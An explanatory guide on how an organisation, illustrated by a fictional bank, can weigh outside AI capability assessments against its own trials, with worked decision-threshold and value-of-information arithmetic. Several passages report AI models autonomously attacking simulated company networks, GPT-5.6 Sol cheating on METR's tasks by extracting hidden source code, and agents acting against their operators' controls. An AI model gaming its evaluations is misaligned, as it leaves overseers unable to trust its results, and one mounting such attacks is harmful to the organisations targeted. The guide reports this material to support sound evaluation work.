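# How organisations should weigh outside threat assessments against their own evaluations of AI systems

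## What outside assessments and an organisation's own tests can each tell it

Organisations that use AI systems, or that criminals might attack with them, can learn what those systems can do by running their own tests or by reading the findings of a developer, a government institute, a private testing group or an intelligence agency. Neither source is better in general, because each helps answer some questions and hardly helps at all with others. An organisation that has both still needs to work out which question it is facing.

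The managers of a fictional regional bank have just read a government institute's report on how well a new AI model can hack. In a simulated company network, the model worked its way from a first foothold to the servers that held the data, without human help. The managers have two decisions to make. Decision A is whether to bring forward security repairs scheduled for next year, including replacing an old remote-access server. Doing so would require overtime and a weekend without online banking. Decision B is whether to let an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions through software by itself, work in payments operations. The agent would run on the same model, match incoming payments to accounts and propose which held payments to release. The report has made the board nervous about both decisions, though it is much more relevant to one than to the other.

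### Three different questions

The institute ran a *capability evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do, usually on set tasks under controlled conditions. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In a recent example from chemistry, Scale AI, working with the US government's testing center, wrote 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends and put them to roughly 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached about 67%. Such figures describe a model's performance on a set of tasks and give no information about who might misuse the model, or against whom.

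For decision A, the repairs, the bank also needs a *threat assessment*, a judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is, based on capability, intent, opportunity and exposure. Capability is whether an attacker using the model could break into a network. Intent is whether any such attacker wants to rob or extort a regional bank. Opportunity depends partly on *safeguards*, the refusals and filters with which a developer stops a released model from giving dangerous help. An attacker who cannot get round them has a much weaker tool than the one the institute may have tested. Exposure is whether the bank has the weaknesses that the model is good at exploiting. The bank's own security team can judge this better than any institute, because it knows details such as how long the old server has gone without updates. The institute's score helps the bank judge only capability. A middling score might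 therefore be reason enough for a poorly defended bank to hurry its repairs, while a well-defended bank might keep to its schedule even after a high one.

Decision B calls for an *own operational evaluation*, which is a test by the deciding organisation, with its own staff, tasks, data and controls, under conditions close to real use. The bank wants to know whether the agent will propose releasing payments that it should hold when it works from the bank's untidy payment records, and whether the clerks who supervise it will notice. The attack score is of little use for this, because a model's skill at breaking into networks is a poor guide to how reliably it reads payment references or matches invoices.

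The attack score still has some bearing on the worst case in decision B, because agents do sometimes act outside their task. The US standards institute NIST and two security agencies thought this enough of a problem to issue guidance on it in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance covers agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. If the bank's agent did this, its hacking skill would affect how much damage it could do. But the score has no bearing on how often the agent will make an ordinary mistake.

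The bank is also unlikely to find the answer to decision B in an outside report. No standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an evaluator using them can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Similarly, checking only that the bank's agent matched a payment correctly can miss that it opened customer files it had no reason to open.

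The bank's trial is an equally weak guide to what attackers can do, even after two months without incident in the payments department. During the trial the agent works on payment records, with the bank's permissions and the developer's safeguards in place. An attacker picks different tasks and tools, and may spend far more on repeated attempts than the bank would on a trial. The bank could also have its security team try to break into the bank's network. That would help with decision A, but mostly by showing how exposed the bank is. The bank would still have to learn from others what the newest models can do when experts use them.

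### Who writes outside assessments, and what they can see

An *outside assessment* is a report on a threat or capability by anyone other than the unit that must decide, and the *assessor* is the person or organisation that produced it. Assessors differ a good deal in what they could examine.

Developers have the fullest access, since they have the model at every stage of its training and can test it before adding safeguards. When they release a model, they often publish a *system card*, which describes their tests and the risks they found. The card may give little detail about how they got their results, as NPR notes, and they are reporting on their own product.

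In the United States the main government assessor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings with evaluators from across government, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No bank will ever have this access, but the bank may not get to read the results either. In November 2026 AP reported that the center had stopped publishing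 its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, publishes the kind of test results that the fictional bank has been reading. It too sees models before release under voluntary agreements, and events in the autumn of 2026 showed that this access is not guaranteed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In the same month, the US government asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*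 (2026) reported that the US had dropped the request by 11 October. Britain's AI minister then announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). The bank may therefore find a careful government report on one model and none on its successor, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous either model is.

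Private evaluators have whatever access the developer grants. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit, works with models that are not yet public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure. Under the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days. Anthropic announced a more extensive arrangement in September 2026, under which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access inside the company. No law requires developers to give any of these groups access.

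Intelligence agencies can find out who is planning attacks and with what tools, which model testing cannot reveal. They can therefore help assess intent and opportunity, the parts of a threat assessment on which evaluators have least to offer. Some agencies now work on AI directly. The US National Security Agency, for example, has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped to write the guidance on misbehaving agents. But an agency can seldom show its sources, so the bank receives a judgement and little of the evidence behind it.

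A report from another department of the same organisation is "outside" in the same sense. Suppose the bank's security department writes a memo on the AI agent, and the head of payments has to decide. She did not see the tests and does not know what the security staff left out for lack of time. They are also responsible for break-ins, while she is responsible for late payments. If the memo summarises the institute's report as well, she is reading that report's findings second-hand. The best-documented case of departments that had reason to doubt one another's test reports is the US Department of Defense.

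### Developmental and operational testing

Military buyers have long distinguished two kinds of test. In *developmental testing*, engineers check components and whole systems against set criteria and specifications. *Operational testing* examines whether the finished system works for its users in realistic conditions, perhaps for the first and only time before it enters service (National Research Council, *Operational Testing and System Acquisition*, 1998). The U.S. Code defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine a weapon's effectiveness and suitability. A system is *operationally effective* to the degree that representative personnel accomplish their mission with it in the environment where they are expected to use it. It is *operationally suitable* to the degree that they can keep it satisfactorily in use, given factors such as its reliability, safety and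 maintenance needs.

The Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile, shows why the distinction matters. GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study by the congressional audit office of how 13 weapons were tested, reports that before a round of test firings, soldiers had to carry the missiles as far as they would on a real mission. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger, and the Army traced the fault to a badly designed external wiring harness, which it replaced. The study also describes a case in which the Army was right to trust its technical tests. After more than 50 later design changes to the Javelin, the Army held that passing those tests was assurance enough. The Pentagon's test office insisted on another operational test, which added confidence by confirming that the changes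 had done no harm.

For the bank, a developer's own tests are roughly developmental and the trial in payments is operational. The parallel is loose, because an institute that measures hacking ability is trying to find out how far the model can go rather than checking it against a specification. The older scheme is also harder to apply to AI. With most weapons, engineers can test under some conditions and estimate performance in between. In DTE&A's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's developmental testers write that a small change in input can change a machine-learning system's behaviour erratically, and that no theory yet justifies such estimates. They conclude that comprehensive testing is unrealistic and that assessment has to continue after a system enters service.

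In the late 1960s the people who tested American weapons often worked for the people who were developing them, and critics attacked the Department of Defense for its testing. In 1971 Congress began to require reports of operational test results, and the Pentagon told each military service to give its operational testing to a command independent of the developers. But each service still planned, ran and reported the tests of its own weapons. Program managers also still had a stake in the results, because they earn promotion by getting their system to the next stage and so have reason to withhold unfavourable data that might delay or end it. Congress had recognised this incentive by the early 1980s, and the National Research Council names it as a primary motive for what followed. According to GAO, conflicts of interest had led to inadequate tests, and the services had fielded new systems that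 performed poorly.

Congress responded by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), over what Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls vehement objections from Pentagon leadership. The Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether a major weapon was tested adequately and whether the tests confirmed that it is effective and suitable. Full-rate production has to wait for that report. Under the U.S. Code, the Director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for buying weapons, and the Director may advise those who do developmental testing but may not be given responsibility for it. Congress created the office so that it would not have to rely on a developer's own account of how well a weapon works. The office has been much smaller since cuts in 2025.

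According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems in fiscal year 2025 and found four of them effective; over the previous nine years, it had found 89 of 167 effective. These are large or militarily important programs, and some were tested early. The figures do not show how often developmental tests had given more favourable results, but they do show that many systems reach an operational test and do not pass it. The same report lists a unit that supplies the testers with intelligence data. A realistic test needs a realistic enemy, and the testers have to learn about the enemy from somebody else. The bank must also rely on outside information about attackers when it tests its own defences.

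### Two opposite errors

*Deference* means adopting an assessor's conclusion without an independent check. It is often sensible. The bank cannot measure the hacking ability of a leading AI model, so if the institute has measured it well, the bank can rely on that result. Deference is a mistake when the report is wrong or doesn't apply to the bank's situation. Suppose nobody was defending the institute's simulated network, while the bank has staff who watch for intruders day and night. A board that accepts the finding unchecked may rush the server replacement and pull its engineers off a less dramatic fault that criminals are already using. Deference can also lead to false reassurance. If the bank skips its own trial because the developer's system card gives a low error rate on office tasks, it may not discover that the agent has trouble with its payment records until customers complain.

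An office set up to check others can also defer to them. Four years after Congress created DOT&E, government auditors found that in many cases its supposedly independent reports were copied word for word from the documents of the services it was meant to check. The office blamed a shortage of staff. It is hard to say how many of the copied passages were wrong, which shows the problem with unchecked deference, since someone who only reads a report may not be able to tell whether it is sound.

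The opposite error is to dismiss a report that is right. The bank's head of technology may object that the institute used a simulation, that nobody has ever broken into the bank and that the old server can wait until next year. All of that can be true while the institute is also right that attackers will soon have a tool that can easily break into such servers. In decision B, the managers may dismiss a report of agents that acted outside their instructions because the bank's own agent made no serious mistake in two weeks. But an agent that acts outside its instructions once in several thousand tasks could easily get through a two-week trial without doing so.

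## Checking what stands behind an outside assessment

The bank's managers can catch some errors of both kinds by reading the institute's report closely before they spend anything on a test. They need to know exactly what the institute claims, what evidence it relies on, and what access it had to the model. They also need to know who did the work, when, and on which version of the model. If the report leaves any of this out, they can ask the assessor, and if nobody will tell them, they should rely on the report less.

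In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

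### What exactly the assessor claims

AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. These qualifications matter to the bank, whose network is not small and, its managers hope, not weakly defended. The test also began after the break-in, so it did not test whether the model could get in through the old remote-access server in decision A. The result does suggest that an intruder who got in could do more damage with less skill than before, which is still a reason to replace the server.

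AISI also notes that the simulation had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The April test is therefore not evidence about whether the bank's security staff would notice the model quickly or miss it.

A failed attempt needs the same careful reading. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the network. A factory owner can therefore infer little from the failure about how well the model attacks industrial equipment.

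Assessors may also use the same word for different things. OpenAI's threshold for its Critical level of hacking ability refers to "hardened" targets, and in September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December AISI announced that Astra had taken over a hardened network, called Zero Energy, in every run it completed.

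Irregular's and AISI's conclusions may be compatible, even though they seem to contradict each other. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that in AISI's simulation, Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly there. Irregular may have been applying a stricter standard. A manager who compares only the conclusions could see a dispute where there is none, and then accept whichever one suits the budget.

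Numbers lose their qualifications in the same way. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, solved Zero Energy in just over five hours. That was the fastest of 12 runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The fastest time is more useful for planning how quickly the bank's security staff must react, while the median is a better guide to what such an attack usually costs.

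### How much the evidence can support

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something and too few to show how often. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with what the testers saw. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

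(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is about 11% to 60%. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The interval for that result is about 31% to 83%.

The two intervals overlap a good deal. If the two versions were equally able and succeeded nine times between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes over a third of the time. AISI had another reason to think the newer version was stronger, because it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of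 12 runs. The interval for that result is about 76% to 100%.

The uncertainty matters less than it seems for decision A, because attackers can try again. Even if the true rate for the April version were only 11%, an attacker with five attempts would succeed about 44% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the earlier ones. The interval accounts only for chance variation across a few runs, not for differences between AISI's network and the bank's.

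The score also depends on how much computing the model can use. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance across seven earlier models rose steadily with each multiplication of the token budget and did not level off. An attacker who uses more tokens than AISI allowed may therefore do better than 3 in 10. Testing without defenders overstates the risk to a bank with good security, but the token limit understates it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

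Sometimes the headline number depends mostly on how the assessor chose to count. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers not to confuse this with how long the model can keep running. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

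METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. This puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

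The rule a reader should prefer depends on the decision. For decision B, the bank wants an agent that does the job as instructed, so cheating is failure, and the managers would learn more from how often the model cheats than from its time horizon. For decision A, counting cheating as success can overstate the threat. Although criminals don't follow rules either, the bank's network contains no hidden file with the right answers, so a model that relied on finding one would do worse there than it did in the test. Other assessors also have to choose how to count cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get around the rules.

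A score can also be wrong because the questions are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that decide whether a model's solution works. AI developers have often quoted their models' scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. (The 59.4% itself does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI looked where it was most likely to find faults.)

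The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a score and familiar problems raise it, and nobody can tell from the score how far the two errors cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The benchmark is called "Verified" because OpenAI paid software developers in 2024 to screen out bad problems, but faulty ones remained, so a label like that gives a buyer little assurance. The bank can't audit a benchmark, but it can ask whether anyone has examined the questions that models get wrong. It could also have one of its own programmers read twenty of them.

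### What access the assessor had

METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol by current standards. OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR had no usable time horizon for the model. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so on that point it was to some extent repeating the developer's own evidence.

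*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessors of the leading AI developers rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. These sources seldom reveal the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest level. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. If that is right, the bank cannot currently get an assessment from anyone that rules out serious deception by an AI developer.

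Access also determines which product a result describes. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results matter for decision A only to the extent that attackers can bypass the safeguards or obtain a similar model that has none.

Even a careful assessor can give a model more access to its target than intended. A misconfigured router let the Astra models reach Zero Energy's internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network. Until it does, Zero Energy is no better a guide than The Last Ones to whether a model could get in through the bank's old server.

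### Who did the work, and who could influence it

Developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They want assessors to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between the industry and the firms that audit it, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

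METR is unusually open about the terms it works under. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR informally understood this review as a check for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR published a similar notice with its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the terms were not unique to GPT-5.6 Sol.

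Critics of the developers have interests too. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and these organisations might well get more work if developers took the paper's advice. AISI depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

Rejecting every report whose author had something to gain would leave the managers with almost nothing to read. It would also be a mistake, because a paid or dependent assessor can still be right. Readers have reason to expect an assessor's errors to favour its interests, so a finding that goes against those interests deserves more trust. For example, METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating in a post that OpenAI had approved, and OpenAI discredited a benchmark it had helped to create. A dependent assessor may also be the only outsider who has examined the model.

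If a developer can block or delay the publication of bad results, their absence is weak evidence that the model is safe. The bank can therefore accept bad news from an assessor that depends on the developer more readily than good news, and it should look for a second source before relying on a low error rate in the developer's system card.

### How old the result is, and which version it covers

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. For example, Mythos Preview had the same name in April and May, but the version was different. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new release. Someone who checked only the name would have applied the April result of 3 in 10 to the May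 version, which had managed 6 in 10.

By December the April report was a poor guide to the leading models. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested as recently as June, failed every time. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, Help Net Security reports.

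An old report can still describe what ordinary criminals have. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag about four to six months behind the leading ones, according to AISI figures that the NCSC cites. The NCSC therefore expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Given that lag, the April results for Mythos Preview might have fairly described what criminals could download by the end of 2026. But AISI had cautioned that its lag figures did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

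For decision A, a finding that models can do something stays valid longer than a finding that they can't, because later models can usually do what earlier ones did, while the next release may overturn a negative result. For decision B, good results can also go out of date, because an update that improves the agent overall may make it worse at reading the bank's payment references. The managers should record the exact version that the system card covers and compare it with the version in the supplier's contract. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the card may stop applying before the contract ends.

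### What a non-expert can find out about the experts

None of the managers can tell whether AISI designed its networks well. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this kind of problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), signs of their interests or biases, and their track records.

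A buyer of AI can read many of the arguments but can seldom follow all of them. Goldman suggested that a novice may still notice how an expert argues, for instance whether one side keeps answering the other's objections while its own go unanswered. AI assessors rarely debate one another in public, so the buyer has to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether an assessor raises objections to its own work. AISI gave reasons why its April result might be too high or too low. That is a good sign, though a confident writer with a bad test could do the same.

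Credentials for AI evaluators are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a body to oversee them. Few evaluation methods are settled enough to certify anyone in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change. Assessors' interests are easier to check when they disclose their terms, as METR does, but the contracts themselves usually stay private.

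Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day. AISI has one public miss, its expectation that Zero Energy would hold. That is a reason to doubt its forecasts more than its measurements. The miss is also slight evidence against the accusation that the institute exaggerates, because it underestimated the models.

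The bank would much rather know how often attackers later broke into the sort of network an assessor had called vulnerable. Such records are hard to find, but the bank could start a small one by noting what each assessor claims about products the bank uses and checking those claims a year later.

### Tracing reports to their origin

Agreement among experts is the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to collect and to misread. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds nothing to his word. The bank's security team might collect articles about Zero Energy from Help Net Security, Engadget, the Hindustan Times and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Because all four describe the same tests by AISI, they would provide weaker confirmation than they appear to.

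Articles with opposite messages can also share a source. In April, Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, although the quoted word "unprecedented" does not appear in AISI's post on the test. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, emphasised that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. A board that read both articles might take one as a warning and the other as a rebuttal, even though both describe the same evaluation.

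Retelling also adds mistakes. Mathur described Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger controls. AISI had used nearly the same words for The Last Ones, and he appears to have conflated the two.

The remedy is to trace claims rather than documents. For each claim that matters to the decision, someone at the bank looks for the test behind it and notes who ran it, when, and on which version of the model. Identical figures or phrases may mean that two documents share an origin. If the search finds no test or other first-hand evidence, the claim is just somebody's opinion. The bank then counts the tests behind the remaining claims.

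Suppose a supplier's brochure, a consultant's briefing and a memo from the bank's own security department all give the same low error rate for the payments agent, and all three figures come from the developer's system card. They count as one source, because if the card is wrong, all three are wrong. American intelligence made a similar error before the Iraq war by treating several reports of mobile weapons laboratories as separate evidence when they came largely from one informant, codenamed Curveball.

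The overlap is often only partial. The NCSC helped to review Zero Energy's security design, and its December warning responded to AISI's result, so the warning is not a second measurement of what the models can do. But the NCSC knows how British organisations protect themselves, and it drew on that knowledge in judging it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The bank should count AISI and the NCSC as one source on capability and the NCSC as a separate source on exposure.

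METR and AISI come closer to being two independent sources on how fast models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The two groups used different tasks, so faulty tasks at one would not explain the other's result. But they tested many of the same models, and both measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. If human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI system, both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

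## Deciding whether to run a test of one's own

A test costs money and holds up the decision, so the bank's managers should run one only if its result could change what they do. They can check this with simple arithmetic. The bank and the figures below are fictional, and real managers would have to estimate their own amounts and probabilities.

### The decision threshold

Bringing the repairs forward (decision A) would cost the bank 0.4 million in overtime and lost business. A successful attack before next year's scheduled date would cost it 20 million, and the repairs would halve the chance of one. If p is the chance of a successful attack without the repairs, the expected cost of waiting is 20p million. The expected cost of acting now is (0.4 + 10p) million, because the bank pays the 0.4 million and still bears half the risk. The two are equal when p is 4%. This is the *decision threshold*,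 the probability of harm at which the better choice changes. At 2%, waiting is better, with an expected cost of 0.4 million compared with 0.6 million for acting. At 10%, acting is better, with an expected cost of 1.4 million compared with 2 million for waiting.

Suppose the bank's security team reads the institute's report and puts the chance of an attack at 6%, while a consultant puts it at 15%. Acting now saves 0.2 million on average if the team is right and 1.1 million if the consultant is. Every credible estimate is above 4%, so no test of the probability can change the choice. The bank should act on the report without running a test to settle the disagreement. If the estimates had run from 1% to 3%, it should have kept to its schedule, also without a test.

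A lot depends on which estimates count as credible. A manager who wants to avoid the overtime can always find somebody who will say 1%, but that estimate should reopen the question only if some evidence supports it.

The general formula is:

threshold = cost of acting / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar formula, with the harm of the treatment in place of the cost of the repairs, and multiplies that harm by a weight for the patient's own values. If the bank's directors mind a weekend without online banking so much that they count the cost of the repairs double, their threshold rises to 8%. The security team's 6% is then too low to justify the repairs, while the consultant's 15% is still high enough, so the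 disagreement now affects the decision.

The other inputs can be wrong too. If the repairs removed only a tenth of the risk, because attackers would mostly find another way in, the threshold would be 20% and neither estimate would reach it. The managers might therefore learn more by asking an engineer what the new server would prevent than by studying the attackers further.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. Suppose the chance of a break-in is 6%, and half of all break-ins cost 40 million while the rest cost nothing. The bank can use 6% with an average loss of 20 million, or 3% with a loss of 40 million. If somebody combines the 3% with the 20 million, the risk looks half as large as it is and falls below the threshold. This mistake is easy to make when one department supplies the probability and another supplies the loss.

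The same paper reports that few doctors use the threshold model in practice, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly different from those at which they treat patients. A board might find 4% just as odd. If so, it should look for an omitted cost before rejecting the calculation.

### What a test is worth

For decision B, the managers think there is a 0.2 probability that the payments agent is unsafe, meaning that it would release enough wrong payments to do serious damage. Deploying it gains the bank 1 million if it is safe and loses 6 million if it is not, so the expected result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 million. Without a test, the bank should therefore decline the agent and gain nothing. It would deploy only if the probability that the agent is unsafe were below one in seven, or about 14.3%.

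Now suppose the bank can run a trial that catches 90% of unsafe agents (its *sensitivity* is 0.9) and passes 80% of safe ones (its *specificity* is 0.8). Imagine 100 banks in the same position, 80 with a safe agent and 20 with an unsafe one. The trial passes 64 of the safe agents and 2 of the unsafe ones. If the banks deploy all 66, they gain 64 million and lose 12 million, which leaves 52 million, or 0.52 million for each of the 100 banks. The other 34 agents fail, and 18 of them are unsafe. Deploying all 34 would lose 92 million, so the banks reject them.

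The bank expects to gain 0.52 million with the trial and nothing without it. The difference is the *value of information*, which is how much running a test first is expected to improve a decision, before subtracting the test's cost. The trial has this value because a pass cuts the chance that the agent is unsafe from 20% to 3%, well below the threshold, and so changes what the bank does.

A less sensitive trial passes more unsafe agents and is worth much less, even if its specificity stays at 0.8:

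| Sensitivity | Chance that the agent is unsafe after a pass | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 0.52 million |
| 0.7 | 8.6% | 0.28 million |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 0.04 million |
| 0.4 | 15.8% | nothing |

For any sensitivity s, deploying after a pass gains 0.64 − 1.2 × (1 − s) million on average, which falls to zero when s is about 0.47. Below that, the bank should decline the agent even after a pass, so it has no reason to run the trial. If managers believed the result anyway and deployed after every pass, the bank would lose 0.08 million on average at a sensitivity of 0.4, compared with nothing if it never tested. Sensitivity depends heavily on how closely the trial resembles real work, so a quick demonstration in the supplier's office could easily fall below 0.47.

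Health economists use the same method to decide which medical research to pay for. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the expected value of a particular set of data from the expected value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty. A perfect test would let the bank deploy every safe agent and no unsafe one, for an expected gain of 0.8 million. The managers can therefore turn down any test that costs more than that without assessing how good it is.

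The bank also has to subtract what the trial costs. Suppose the clerks' time costs 0.1 million and the trial takes two months. If the 1 million is a year's savings, the delay loses a sixth of it whenever a safe agent passes, which averages about 0.11 million across all outcomes. The trial is still worth about 0.3 million after both costs.

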